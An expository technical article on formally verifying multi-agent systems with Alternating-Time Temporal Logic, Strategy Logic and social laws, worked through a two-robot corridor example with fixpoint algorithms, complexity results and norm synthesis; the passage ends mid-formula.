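# Formally verifying what coalitions of AI agents can be obliged and able to ensure

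## Agents, norms and what a group can ensure

Formal verification uses mathematics to determine whether a system has a stated property. In model checking, one of its main branches, an engineer describes the system as a set of states with transitions between them, writes the property as a logical formula, and runs a program that computes whether the formula is true of the description. Since the late 1990s, researchers have extended the method to systems of several agents. An agent here is anything in the model that chooses actions, such as a program, a robot, a trained network, or a person.

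Verifying such a system takes a model of the agents and their options, and a claim about what some group of them can bring about. Often there is also a norm, a rule that forbids or requires certain behaviour in stated circumstances, and the question is how it affects whether the claim is true. If all the robots in a warehouse had to keep right, could each still reach its shelf? Could a single robot that ignored the rule block an aisle? A model checker answers such questions for every course of events the model allows, whereas a simulation would sample only some.

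What agents will do, can do and ought to do are distinct but easily confused. Suppose two robots meet at a corridor too narrow for both. Whether they will both get through depends on their programs. They can both get through if some combination of actions open to them would achieve it, even if their programs never produce that combination. It may be true that one of them ought to wait even if it is about to drive in. Whatever is necessarily true is true, but what is obligatory may not be, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), because agents can violate their obligations.

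### Origins

The subject has roots in robotics, philosophical logic and the verification of hardware and software. In robotics, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, developed the idea, already made explicit by Moses and Tennenholtz, of governing robots by laws fixed in advance, like the rule of keeping to the right of the road. They had in mind a Stanford project to fill a new building with a hundred or so mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. Nobody could write one program for all of them, and letting the robots resolve each encounter as it arose, by negotiation or by appeal to a central controller, risked giving them more encounters than they could handle.

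Shoham and Tennenholtz also proved what such laws achieve on an idealised grid of n by n points. For robots with no sensors, one law sends all of them round the whole grid in a single snaking loop. No two ever collide, and each robot reaches any goal within a number of steps proportional to n², though it may take that long even when the goal is next door. If the robots can detect others one step away, a more permissive law lets them take much more direct routes. Shoham and Tennenholtz remark that forbidding all motion would prevent collisions but would be inappropriate. A law therefore has to be judged by what it leaves possible as well as by what it rules out, and much of the later formal work is an attempt to state precisely what a law leaves possible.

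Their theorems assume that every programmer follows the law. Tennenholtz (1998) later conceded that this is a gap, because following some laws might be irrational when each agent has a different designer.

Ernst Mally published a symbolic system of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, in 1926, and Georg Henrik von Wright's work of 1951 developed the subject into a full branch of logic. Deontic logic is used to reason about what ought to be the case, but its basic systems do not represent who is able to do what.

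The account of ability came from computer science. Older temporal logics can state that something happens on every possible future path, or on at least one, but neither claim quite suits a component that shares its world with others. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, first presented in 1997 and published in full in 2002) discusses a processor that needs access to a memory cell. An older logic can express that access is possible if all the processors cooperate. The paper's logic, ATL, can express what the engineer needs to know, which is whether this processor can get access whatever the others do. Pauly (1999), in *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic*, arrived at a closely related logic from social choice theory. Its basic claim is that a coalition can guarantee that the next state, after everyone acts, falls within a given set.

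*Social Laws in Alternating Time*, by van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge, combined these strands by defining a social law as a pair consisting of a list of forbidden actions and an objective written as an ATL formula. A model checker can then compute whether a law achieves its objective. People now use ATL and related logics to verify real designs as well as toy ones. *I Would If I Could*, by Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann (2026), lists electronic voting protocols, autonomous submarines and smart contracts among the systems verified so far.

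### The model, and two robots at a corridor

The standard model is the concurrent game structure. "Concurrent" means that all agents choose their actions at the same moment, none seeing the others' choices first. It consists of:

- a finite set of agents and a finite set of states;
- for each agent and each state, a non-empty set of actions available to that agent there;
- a transition function, which takes a state and one available action per agent and returns the next state;
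- a labelling, which lists the basic facts true in each state.

We use a small example throughout. Robots a and b start at opposite ends of a single-lane corridor, and each has to reach the other end. Each can go or wait. If both go at once, they crash. A robot that has passed can only wait, and nothing further happens after a crash or once both are through. The table lists a's choice first in each joint action.

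| State | a can | b can | Next state | Facts true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | go, wait | go, wait | (go, go): crash; (go, wait): a-through; (wait, go): b-through; (wait, wait): start | none |
| a-through | wait | go, wait | (wait, go): both-through; (wait, wait): a-through | a-passed |
| b-through | go, wait | wait | (go, wait): both-through; (wait, wait): b-through | b-passed |
| both-through | wait | wait | both-through | a-passed, b-passed |
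| crash | wait | wait | crash | crash |

That makes five states and ten transitions. The final states loop back to themselves because the logic works with infinite paths, so time must continue even when nothing changes.

The definition rests on three assumptions that are easy to miss. *A minimal coalition logic* (2024) lists them as seriality, independence and determinism. Roughly, they mean that there is always an available action, one agent's choice never removes another's option in the same instant, and a joint choice has exactly one result. Independence may not hold when two robots reach for the same tool, and determinism may not hold on a slippery floor. A modeller can often repair this, for instance by adding an agent that stands for the floor, but must choose to do so. The corridor example satisfies all three assumptions. It also assumes that both robots always know which state they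 are in, which real robots often do not.

### Strategies and formulas

A coalition is any set of agents considered as acting together. It may be a single agent, all of them, or none. A strategy tells an agent which available action to take, either in each state or, more generously, after each history of states so far. Alur and colleagues allow the strategy to depend on the history, and observe that for ATL on finite models this buys nothing: if any strategy works, so does one that looks only at the current state. (The equivalence fails for the richer logic ATL*.)

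A joint strategy for a coalition A fixes a strategy for each member and leaves all other agents free to act as they like. Its outcomes from a given state are the infinite paths that can result. For example, if a's strategy is to go at start, its outcomes from that state pass through either a-through or crash, depending on what b does.

The central formula is ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ, where ψ is a condition on the future. It is true at a state if A has some joint strategy such that ψ holds on every outcome. ATL allows four forms of condition:

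- Xφ: φ is true at the next step;
- Fφ: φ is true now or at some future point;
- Gφ: φ is true now and always from now on;
- φ U χ: χ becomes true at some point, and φ is true until then.

Formulas can also use "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and a statement about one coalition can contain a statement about another. ATL does not allow future conditions to be combined directly under one coalition, as in "a can ensure, with a single strategy, that it gets through and that there is never a crash". Expressing this requires ATL*, which allows richer conditions on the future but takes much more computation to check.

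Here are three formulas about the corridor, all true at start.

The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G ¬crash means that robot a has a strategy that keeps the system crash-free forever, whatever b does. The strategy is to always wait.

⟨⟨a,b⟩⟩(¬crash U (a-passed ∧ b-passed)) means that a and b can together ensure that they both get through without a crash on the way. They can do this by having one wait until the other has passed.

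The formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(a-passed → ⟨⟨b⟩⟩X b-passed) means that, whatever the agents do, whenever a has passed, b can ensure that b has passed by the next step. The empty coalition ∅ has no choices, so the condition after ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ must hold on every path. The coalition of all agents controls every choice, so it can ensure any condition that holds on at least one path.

"Whatever the others do" is meant literally. In the game that Alur and colleagues use to explain the formula, the coalition commits to its move at each step, and an opponent then picks everyone else's. Robot b therefore counts as an opponent in a claim about a, even though b has nothing to gain from a crash. So when ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is false, A cannot guarantee ψ, though it may still achieve it nearly every time in practice.

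### Why a group's ability is not a sum

F a-passed is the goal that robot a gets through at some point. At start, a cannot ensure this alone. If a never goes, it never passes, and if its strategy has it go at some moment, b may go at the same moment. Robot b cannot ensure it alone either, since a may wait forever even if b stands aside. Together, they can ensure it in one step by choosing (go, wait). Checking each agent separately would miss this joint ability.

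Alur and colleagues describe an even simpler case, in which two players each pick one of two moves and p is true exactly when the moves match. Neither player alone can make p true or make it false, but together they can do either. Galimullin and colleagues give a more concrete example, in which two robots carry an oxygen tank too heavy for one robot and can deliver it only by moving in the same direction.

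If separate agents can each ensure something, together they can ensure both things, because each follows its own strategy. At start, a can ensure by going that the system leaves that state, and b can ensure by waiting that the next step brings no crash. If a goes and b waits, a gets through. But a single agent that can ensure either of two things may not be able to ensure both. At a-through, b can pass at the next step or stay where it is, but it cannot do both.

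When a coalition cannot ensure a condition, the remaining agents may still be unable to prevent it. Robot a cannot ensure that it gets through, but b cannot stop it either, because every strategy of b's leaves some path on which a passes. If b waits at start, a may go; if b goes, a may wait and follow afterwards. This happens because the robots move at the same time. Alur and colleagues note that where agents take turns, either a coalition can ensure a condition or the remaining agents can prevent it.

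⟨⟨a,b⟩⟩ means that a good joint plan exists, but not that the robots will settle on it. The corridor has two equally good plans, one in which a goes first and one in which b does. If each robot follows the plan in which it goes first, they crash. If each defers to the other, both wait, possibly for ever. Even competent, well-meaning robots can fail in these ways if nobody has told them which plan to use. A norm can specify the plan. N1, which forbids b to go at start, singles out the plan in which a goes first.

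### Regimentation, sanction and mere obligation

N1 does not specify what happens if b goes anyway. A designer can regiment the norm, which means making the forbidden action impossible, so that b can only wait at start. Or the designer can leave the action available and attach a sanction, a penalty that b incurs by taking it. N1 can also be only an obligation, in which case b can go and the only consequence in the model is a mark recording the violation.

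Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013), in *Regulated MAS*, separate agents that cannot violate a constraint from agents that choose not to, a basic distinction they credit to Jones and Sergot. On their view, a perfectly regimented norm, which agents cannot violate, looks more like a law of physics than a norm. Their banking example illustrates what can typically be regimented and what cannot. A bank's software can keep an account from going below zero, but it cannot stop the customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds.

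Regimenting N1 deletes transitions from the model, so the truth of ATL formulas can change. For example, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬crash is false at start in the original corridor and true once b can only wait there. A mere obligation deletes nothing and only adds a label, so every formula about crashing and passing keeps its truth value. *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, by Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, represents a norm this way, by marking as violations the states to which the forbidden action leads. In the corridor those are crash and b-through, which the system can enter only if b goes at start. Sanctions need payoffs, which ATL does not have, because a penalty works by making the agent worse off if it violates the norm. They also need an enforcer, and Grossi and colleagues point out that an enforcer has choices too, and so may need a norm of its own.

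Regimentation removes the problem of disobedience, but it often isn't available. A library, for example, can't make it physically impossible to keep a book too long. There is also a case against regimentation where it is available. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that a capable agent should sometimes break a norm. They give the example of a robot guide dog whose user commands it to cross on green while a car is running the red light. Their argument is conceptual and they built no system to test it, but the corridor example gives it slight support. If agent a breaks down at its end of the corridor and N1 is regimented, agent b waits forever at an empty lane. But if agent b is free to judge when agent a has broken down, it may judge wrongly, so the guarantee against crashes is lost.

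### Four questions about a norm

Anyone who proposes a norm for a group of agents can put four questions to a model.

1. Does the rule work? A norm is effective if its objective holds once the agents follow it. N1 is effective against crashes. It does not get anyone through the corridor if a also waits, which is why a stricter norm, N2, adds that a may not wait at start.
2. Can those bound by it comply? For b, waiting at start is always possible. It would be another matter to oblige a to reach the far side, since a cannot ensure that alone, and whether such an obligation even makes sense depends on which of several readings one gives to "ought implies can".
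3. Who must comply? N1 binds only b. In a larger group, the objective may survive violations by some agents and fail with a violation by one particular other.
4. What does enforcement take? The designer may be able to remove the action. Otherwise someone has to detect the violation and impose a penalty large enough to matter to b.

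## How a model checker computes what a coalition can ensure

Answering any of these questions involves deciding whether formulas such as ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fφ are true at a given state. In the corridor, one could try every strategy, because robot a has a real choice in only two states and so has only four memoryless strategies. With thirty such states, it would have more than a billion. Model checkers therefore work backwards from the goal, handling whole sets of states at a time, instead of listing the strategies.

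### One step back

The basic operation is Pre. For a coalition A and a set of states X, Pre(A, X) is the set of states in which A has a joint action that leads into X whatever the other agents choose. To compute it, the model checker goes through A's joint actions in each state and lists the next states that each one could lead to, depending on what the other agents do. If every state listed for some joint action is in X, the starting state belongs to Pre(A, X).

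At start, the lists are as follows.

| Coalition | Choice at start | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| a | go | crash, a-through |
| a | wait | b-through, start |
| b | go | crash, b-through |
| b | wait | a-through, start |
| a and b | any of the four pairs | one state, fixed by the pair |
| ∅ | none | all four |

Let X be {a-through, b-through}. Agent a could get the system into X by doing the opposite of whatever b does, but a has to choose without knowing what b will do, and neither of a's two lists contains only states in X. So start is not in Pre(a, X), and a cannot ensure that somebody gets through at the next step.

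### Repeating the step

A coalition can ensure Fφ at a state if φ is already true there, or if it can force the next state to be one from which it can ensure Fφ. The set Z of all such states therefore satisfies the equation

Z = (states where φ is true) ∪ Pre(A, Z).

A set that satisfies such an equation is called a fixpoint, because putting it into the right-hand side gives the same set back. To find Z, the program starts with the states where φ is true and repeatedly adds the states in Pre(A, Z) until there are no new ones to add.

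For ⟨⟨a,b⟩⟩F(a-passed ∧ b-passed), the computation runs like this:

- Z starts as {both-through}, the only state where the goal is true.
- The first round adds a-through, where b can go, and b-through, where a can go.
- The second round adds start, since (go, wait) leads to a-through and (wait, go) leads to b-through.
- The third round adds nothing, because crash leads only to itself.

Since start is in the final set, the two robots can ensure at start that both get through.

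For ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F a-passed, the claim that a can get itself through, Z starts as {a-through, both-through}. The first round adds b-through, where a has the corridor to itself and can go. The second round does not add start. If a goes, b may go too, which leads to crash, a state outside Z. If a waits, b may wait too, which leaves them in start, also outside Z. The computation therefore stops at {a-through, b-through, both-through}, and a alone cannot guarantee its passage from start.

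This is the least fixpoint, the smallest set that satisfies the equation, and F requires the smallest. The set {start, a-through, b-through, both-through} also satisfies the equation. It can include start because a can wait there, and waiting leads either to b-through or back to start, which are both in the set. This reasoning is circular, and it would count a as able to pass even if a put off passing forever. Building the set up from the goal rules this out, because each added state is a definite number of steps from the goal.

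For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gφ, the circularity is harmless because the formula requires the system to stay in good states forever. The equation becomes Z = (states where φ is true) ∩ Pre(A, Z), and the answer is its greatest fixpoint. The program starts with all the states where φ is true and repeatedly removes those from which the coalition cannot keep the system inside the remaining set.

To check ⟨⟨b⟩⟩G ¬a-passed, the claim that b can keep a from ever passing, the algorithm starts with Z = {start, b-through, crash}. It first removes b-through, because a can go from there. It then removes start, because if b goes, the next state may be b-through, which is no longer in the set, and if b waits, a may pass. This leaves only crash. Since start is in neither this set nor the set of states where a can ensure its own passage, the algorithm confirms the earlier observation that a cannot guarantee passage and b cannot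 prevent it.

Alur and colleagues put these steps together into an algorithm, which in slightly simplified form reads:

```
states(φ):
  basic fact p      →  the states whose label contains p
  ¬θ                →  all states except states(θ)
  θ1 ∨ θ2           →  states(θ1) ∪ states(θ2)
  ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X θ          →  Pre(A, states(θ))
  ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G θ          →  Z := states(θ)
                       repeat  Z := Z ∩ Pre(A, Z)
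                       until Z stops changing;  return Z
  ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(θ1 U θ2)    →  Z := states(θ2)
                       repeat  Z := Z ∪ (states(θ1) ∩ Pre(A, Z))
                       until Z stops changing;  return Z
```

F needs no separate line, because Fθ is the same as "true U θ". The program evaluates nested formulas from the inside out. To evaluate ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(a-passed → ⟨⟨b⟩⟩X b-passed), it first computes where ⟨⟨b⟩⟩X b-passed is true, which gives {a-through, b-through, both-through}. It then treats those states as if they were labelled with a basic fact.

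### What this costs

Alur and colleagues proved that the computation takes time proportional to m·ℓ, where m is the number of transitions in the model and ℓ is the length of the formula. Recomputing Pre from scratch in every round would be slower, since there can be as many rounds as states. A faster program keeps a counter for each joint action the coalition can take in each state. The counter records how many of the action's possible next states are still outside Z. When it reaches zero, the program adds that action's state to Z. This way, the program processes each transition only once.

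Checking ATL is P-complete. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of the size of the input. "Complete" means that the problem is among the hardest in P, because every other problem in the class can be translated into it with little computation. Ability is somewhat harder to check than possibility. To find out whether some path reaches a goal, a program only has to search a graph, which takes very little memory. To find out whether a coalition can ensure the goal, it has to alternate between looking for some action by the coalition and considering every action by the other agents.

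*Changing the Rules of the Game* (Galimullin, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2025) applies the same routine to models that the formula modifies, for instance by redirecting a transition, and shows that model checking remains P-complete.

These results measure time relative to the size of the game graph written out in full, which can be enormous. Twenty robots with two actions each have over a million joint actions in a single state. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Multiagent Systems* (2026) reports that the problem is EXP-complete on compactly described models, so it can take exponential time.

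### Richer conditions: from formula to game

Robot a can ensure that there is never a crash and that, if b ever gets through, a gets through as well. It waits until b has passed and then follows. Putting both conditions under one strategy takes ATL*:

⟨⟨a⟩⟩(G ¬crash ∧ (F b-passed → F a-passed)).

The algorithm above does not handle such a formula. In general, whether a path is on course to satisfy a combined condition depends on what has already happened along it, which the model's current state may not record. The standard solution is to translate the condition into an automaton, a small machine that reads the facts true in each state of the path and records the relevant history. Four automaton states are enough here: *fresh* (nobody has passed), *owed* (b has passed and a has not), *paid* (a has passed) and *broken* (there has been a crash).

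Each automaton state also has a number called its priority. We can give *fresh* and *paid* priority 2, and *owed* and *broken* priority 1. A path satisfies the condition exactly when the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. If both robots wait at start forever, every priority on the path is 2, so the path satisfies the condition, as it should because b never passed. If b passes and a never follows, the priorities are eventually all 1, so the path violates the condition.

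More priorities allow subtler conditions. Alur and colleagues give the example of a player who must ensure that either requests eventually stop or grants keep coming forever. One can encode this condition by assigning 2 to a grant, 1 to a request without a grant, and 0 to everything else.

The checker then runs the automaton alongside the model. A position in this product is a pair such as (b-through, *owed*). *ATL*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) splits each step in two, as in the game used to explain ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ: the coalition moves first, then the others reply. The result is a parity game, which two sides play on a graph whose positions carry priorities. Under the definition in *Lasso Games* (2026), one side wins if the highest priority seen infinitely often is even, and the other side wins otherwise.

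In the corridor, robot a picks "wait" at (start, *fresh*). Robot b can then keep the game there or move it to (b-through, *owed*). From (b-through, *owed*), robot a goes and the game reaches (both-through, *paid*). The highest recurring priority is 2 in either case, so robot a wins the game and the formula is true at start.

In a parity game, one side always has a winning strategy that depends only on the current position. But a position includes the state of the automaton, so the same strategy can require memory in the original model. Some ATL* goals do require memory. Suppose the two robots have to stay put for one step and have robot a through after the second. They must choose (wait, wait) at start and then (go, wait) in the same state, which no memoryless strategy can do.

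The automaton accounts for most of the computation, because it can have on the order of 2^(2^n) states for a condition of length n. Alur and colleagues, who used a different kind of automaton in their proof, showed that checking ATL* is 2EXPTIME-complete, which means that doubly exponential time is enough and no method can do substantially better on all inputs. This lower bound does not depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP. It is less discouraging than it sounds, because formulas are usually short and models large. For any fixed formula, the time is polynomial in the size of the model, although in the proof by Alur and colleagues the degree grows quickly with the length of the formula.

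Many practical questions need only a small addition to ATL, such as a fairness assumption. Robot a cannot guarantee its passage, partly because b may wait at start forever. If we assume that b does not, a can let b go first and then follow, so ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F a-passed becomes true at start.

Weak fairness requires an agent to take an action eventually if it is permanently able to, while strong fairness requires this even if the agent is only able to again and again. Alur and colleagues describe a train that asks a controller for permission to cross and must ask again if refused. Strong fairness lets the train ensure that it eventually crosses, but weak fairness does not, because each refusal briefly leaves the controller with no request to grant. Checking takes polynomial time with weak fairness but is PSPACE-complete with strong fairness, so a polynomial amount of memory is still enough but the time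 may be exponential.

### Giving strategies names

ATL and ATL* can state that a strategy exists but cannot refer back to it, whereas Strategy Logic can. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman introduced Strategy Logic for two players who take turns, and *Reasoning About Strategies* (Mogavero, Murano and colleagues, 2011) extended it to many agents acting at once. In the extended version, ⟨⟨x⟩⟩ means "there is a strategy x", x means "for every strategy x", and (a, x) means "agent a follows x". If b is the only other agent, the ATL* formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ψ becomes ⟨⟨x⟩⟩y(a, x)(b, y)ψ.

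With names, one strategy can go to two agents. The formula

⟨⟨x⟩⟩(a, x)(b, x) F(a-passed ∧ b-passed)

asks whether both robots could get through by following the same strategy. At start they could not. Both see the same history, so both take the same action, and they either crash or wait. Yet ⟨⟨a,b⟩⟩F(a-passed ∧ b-passed) is true there. The robots need something that treats them differently, such as the norm N1.

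Names also make it possible to state a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own. Mogavero and colleagues do this for agents that each have one goal, which they either reach or miss. If a's goal is ψa and b's is ψb, an equilibrium exists when

⟨⟨x⟩⟩⟨⟨y⟩⟩(a, x)(b, y)[(⟨⟨z⟩⟩(a, z)ψa → ψa) ∧ (⟨⟨z⟩⟩(b, z)ψb → ψb)].

In words, there are strategies x for a and y for b such that, if a could reach its goal by switching to some z while b keeps to y, then a already reaches it, and likewise for b. Suppose each robot's goal is to get through. "Both always go" is then not an equilibrium, because a could wait for b to pass and then follow. Neither is "both always wait", because whatever fixed strategy one robot follows, the other has a strategy that gets it through. For the same reason, both robots get through in every equilibrium. The formula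 is true at start, but it doesn't determine which equilibrium the robots will settle on.

Mogavero and colleagues proved that model checking full Strategy Logic is non-elementary, meaning that no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the time as formulas grow. Each switch between "there is" and "for every" can add another level to the tower. Starting from 5, one exponential gives 2^5 = 32, a second gives about 4 billion, and a third gives a number with more than a billion digits. Again, the difficulty comes from the formula, and for a fixed formula the time is polynomial in the size of the model.

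Their one-goal fragment avoids the tower of exponentials. Each future condition in this fragment has its own block of strategy quantifiers and a single assignment of strategies to all agents. The fragment includes the shared-strategy formula above but not the equilibrium formula, because the latter compares what happens under different assignments. Model checking is 2EXPTIME-complete for both this fragment and ATL*, although the fragment can express strictly more than ATL*.

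This is because, in the one-goal fragment, a strategy chosen in response to another need depend only on what the other does on the history that has occurred. A choice between whole strategies therefore breaks down into choices between actions, one step at a time, much as it does with Pre. In the full logic, the right choice may also depend on what the other strategy would do in situations that never arise.

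| Logic | What it can state | Checking an explicit model |
|---|---|---|
| ATL | one future condition per coalition | P-complete |
| ATL with strong fairness | the same, assuming agents do not neglect some actions forever | PSPACE-complete |
| ATL* | combined conditions under one strategy | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| One-goal Strategy Logic | also shared strategies and any order of quantifiers | 2EXPTIME-complete |
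| Strategy Logic | also equilibria | non-elementary |

All of these figures assume that every agent can see the current state. Hidden information changes them considerably.

### Verdict, strategy, counterexample

The algorithm computes the set of states where the formula is true, then checks whether the initial state is in it. If it is, a checker can also return a strategy. For a G condition, the strategy can use any action that is sure to keep the system inside the final set. For an F condition, the checker has to record, for each state, a joint action that caused the algorithm to add that state to the set. For start, this is (go, wait) or (wait, go). Choosing (wait, wait) at start would also keep the two robots inside the final set for F(a-passed ∧ b-passed), but if they chose it every time, they would never arrive. A user can check a strategy independently by deleting the actions it does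 not choose and testing whether the condition holds on every remaining path.

When a claim about all paths is false, a single path is enough to refute it. For ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬crash, that is the path from start to crash. One bad path is not enough to refute a claim about ability, since a better strategy might have avoided it. The counterexample has to contain a reply to everything the coalition might try. For ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F a-passed at start, the replies are "if a goes, b goes" and "if a waits, b waits". These replies prove only that a cannot guarantee passing. Agent b could not use them as a plan, because it does not see a's action before choosing its own.

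Either way, the verdict applies to the model, which Alur and colleagues describe as a finite-state abstraction of the system. If a real robot needs several seconds to clear the corridor and the other can drive in behind it, the corridor model has no state for what happens next, so the checker's verdicts do not cover it.

What a coalition can ensure can also depend on details that don't change which paths are possible. Alur and colleagues compare two models with exactly the same paths, which differ only in whether the environment can react to a process within the same step. The environment can keep two variables equal forever only in the model where it can react. A similar change in the corridor example would be to give b a sensor fast enough to copy a's action as a takes it. The possible paths stay the same, so recorded runs of the robots would fit both models equally well. But b can now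 carry out the replies in the counterexample, so ⟨⟨b⟩⟩G ¬a-passed, which was false at start, becomes true. The claim that a can avoid a crash by waiting stays true, because Pre already took every possible reply into account.

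## Norms as forbidden actions

To compute a norm's effects, a model checker needs the norm in a form that changes the model. In the social laws of van der Hoek and colleagues, that form is a "behavioural constraint", which lists, for each agent and action, the states in which the agent may not take that action. A program implements the constraint by deleting every transition that involves a forbidden action. The result is still a concurrent game structure, so the standard ATL algorithm runs on it unchanged.

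The list of forbidden actions must leave every agent at least one action in every state, as any concurrent game structure requires. A designer can require an action by forbidding all the alternatives.

Deleting transitions assumes that every agent follows the norm. The results are the same whether agents cannot break the norm or choose not to. But if an agent does break it, the reduced model has no transition for that action, so its results no longer apply.

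### N1 and N2 in the corridor

N1 forbids b to go at start, which deletes (go, go) and (wait, go) there. N2 also forbids a to wait at start, so that only (go, wait) is left. Running the ATL algorithm on the three models gives these results at start:

| Claim | Formula | No norm | N1 | N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crash can occur | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬crash | false | true | true |
| a can guarantee its passage | ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F a-passed | false | true | true |
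| a is certain to pass | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F a-passed | false | false | true |
| a can avoid ever passing | ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G ¬a-passed | true | true | false |
| b can guarantee its passage | ⟨⟨b⟩⟩F b-passed | false | false | true |
| b is certain to pass | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F b-passed | false | false | false |

N1 binds only b and gives a guarantee only to a. If a waits forever, which N1 allows, b never gets its turn. Under N2, b can go through once a has, although nothing compels it to.

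van der Hoek and colleagues prove two general facts about such deletions. Anything that holds on all paths still holds afterwards, since the reduced model has fewer paths. And the agents acting all together never gain a possibility they did not have before. The abilities of a single agent can change in either direction, however. N1 gives a the ability to guarantee its passage, and N2 takes away its ability to stay where it is.

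### Effective, feasible, and how to find one

A social law with objective φ is effective if ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩Gφ is true at the initial state of the reduced model, which means that φ holds in every state that law-abiding agents can reach. Checking this takes polynomial time, because deleting the transitions is quick and the rest is ordinary ATL model checking.

Whether a law is effective depends heavily on the objective. Van der Hoek and colleagues consider an eastbound and a westbound train that share a tunnel. If the objective is only that the two are never in the tunnel together, a law that forbids both trains from moving is effective. They therefore add to the objective that a waiting train must be able to enter the tunnel safely and that a train in the tunnel must be able to leave at the next step. They also forbid trains from lingering in the tunnel, since one could otherwise keep the other waiting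 outside forever.

A similar objective for the corridor is

¬crash ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F a-passed ∧ ⟨⟨b⟩⟩F b-passed.

N2 is effective for this objective. N1 is not, because the last part is false at start.

An objective is feasible if at least one effective law exists for it, and synthesis means producing such a law. In the corridor, each robot has a real choice in two states. For each of these four choices, a law can forbid going, forbid waiting, or forbid neither, so there are 3⁴ = 81 possible laws. Twelve of them achieve the objective above. They are N2, its mirror image in which b goes first, and variants of these two that differ only in what they forbid after start. With thirty choices instead of four, there would be about 200 trillion possible laws.

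Feasibility is NP-complete. A program can check a proposed law in polynomial time, but no known method always finds one in polynomial time. Finding one is hard because bans interact. Forbidding b to go at start gives a its guarantee but leaves b without one. Forbidding a to wait, with no other ban, gives b a guarantee, since b can let a through and then follow, but a may run into b. Only the two bans together achieve the objective, so a program cannot find the law by testing each ban on its own.

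If the objective mentions only facts, such as ¬crash, this difficulty does not arise, because an extra ban can never make a crash possible. The objective is then feasible exactly when all the agents together can keep it true forever. A model checker can test this in polynomial time, and the strategy it finds also gives a law, which forbids every action the strategy does not use.

This shortcut fails for objectives about ability, because it evaluates abilities in the model from before the law was imposed. Van der Hoek and colleagues give the objective p ∧ ⟨⟨i⟩⟩F ¬p, which requires that p is true and that agent i can make it false. Although the agents may well be able to stay forever in states where both parts hold, no law can secure the objective, because a law that guarantees p has to block the states where p is false, which i must be able to reach.

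An objective can also refer to what is legal. In the train example, a law that prevents collisions can always leave the eastbound train free to move, or always the westbound train, but not both. To handle such objectives with MOCHA, an existing ATL model checker, van der Hoek and colleagues add "controller" agents to the model, which switch the other agents' actions on and off. For objectives without strategic operators, finding a law then amounts to determining what the controllers can ensure.

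In *Automated Synthesis of Social Laws in STRIPS* (2020), Nir, Shleyfman and Karpas synthesize laws for agents described in a planning language by searching through the possible laws. They test each candidate with an existing verification procedure and use the information it returns to guide the search. In *The Complexity of Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2022), Logan, Dell'Anna and colleagues start from recordings of behaviour, each marked by whether it met the objective, and find that synthesis is NP-complete here too. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026) encodes ATL objectives as numerical constraints within a scheme that also involves payments.

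### Putting the norm into the formula

The deletion method produces a separate model for each norm. To compare norms within one formula, *On the Logic of Normative Systems* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) leaves the model unchanged and refers to each norm by name. Its Normative Temporal Logic is based on CTL, an older temporal logic with one operator for "on all paths" and another for "on some path". The new logic replaces these with Oₙ and Pₙ, which consider only the paths that norm system n allows. Oₙφ, read "φ is obligatory under n", means that φ holds on all the paths n allows, and Pₙφ means that φ holds on at least one of them.

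In the corridor, O_N2 F a-passed is true at the start, but O_N1 F a-passed is false because N1 lets agent a wait forever. P_N1 F b-passed is true because N1 allows agent b to follow a through.

Obligation in this sense is broader than in everyday use, because it covers everything that is unavoidable under compliance. The corridor system can never leave the state crash, so O_N1 G crash is true there, although nobody would say that the robots ought to remain crashed. The logic also has no coalitions, so it cannot express that b can guarantee its passage under N2.

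Ågotnes and colleagues distinguish four model-checking problems, depending on whether the model is written out in full or described compactly, and whether the user supplies the norms that the formula names. The problems range from P-complete to EXPTIME-hard. If the user does not supply the norms, the checker must determine whether any norms would make the formula true, which is a form of synthesis.

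Another drawback of lists is that they refer to the states of one model, so a designer who adds a second corridor has to write a new list. *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2024) instead attaches a condition to each action the law regulates, and the agent may take the action only where the condition is true. N1 becomes "b may go only where a has passed".

The condition can be any ATL formula, so it can refer to abilities. Suppose each robot may go only in states where it can ensure that it has passed by the next step. Neither robot can ensure this at the start, so both have to wait forever, even though the norm seems a sensible precaution and treats them alike.

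Galimullin and Kuijer also define one operation for applying laws together and another for applying them in sequence, and the results can differ. In the corridor, N1 can be combined with the rule that a may go only where it can ensure its passage at the next step. If the checker evaluates both conditions in the original model, neither robot may go at start. If it applies N1 first and evaluates a's condition in the resulting model, a can safely go because b now has to wait.

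They prove that checking such laws is P-complete and that synthesizing them remains NP-complete, even when the program has to find several laws at once. The synthesis result is not obvious, because the only suitable conditions might have been very long formulas. The proof shows that if a suitable law exists, so does one with reasonably short conditions.

Laws can also give agents new options. ATL with Dynamic Actions, which Galimullin and colleagues introduce in *I Would If I Could*, has operators that grant or revoke actions in the middle of a formula. For instance,

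[¬a-passed : go → b]⁻ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬crash

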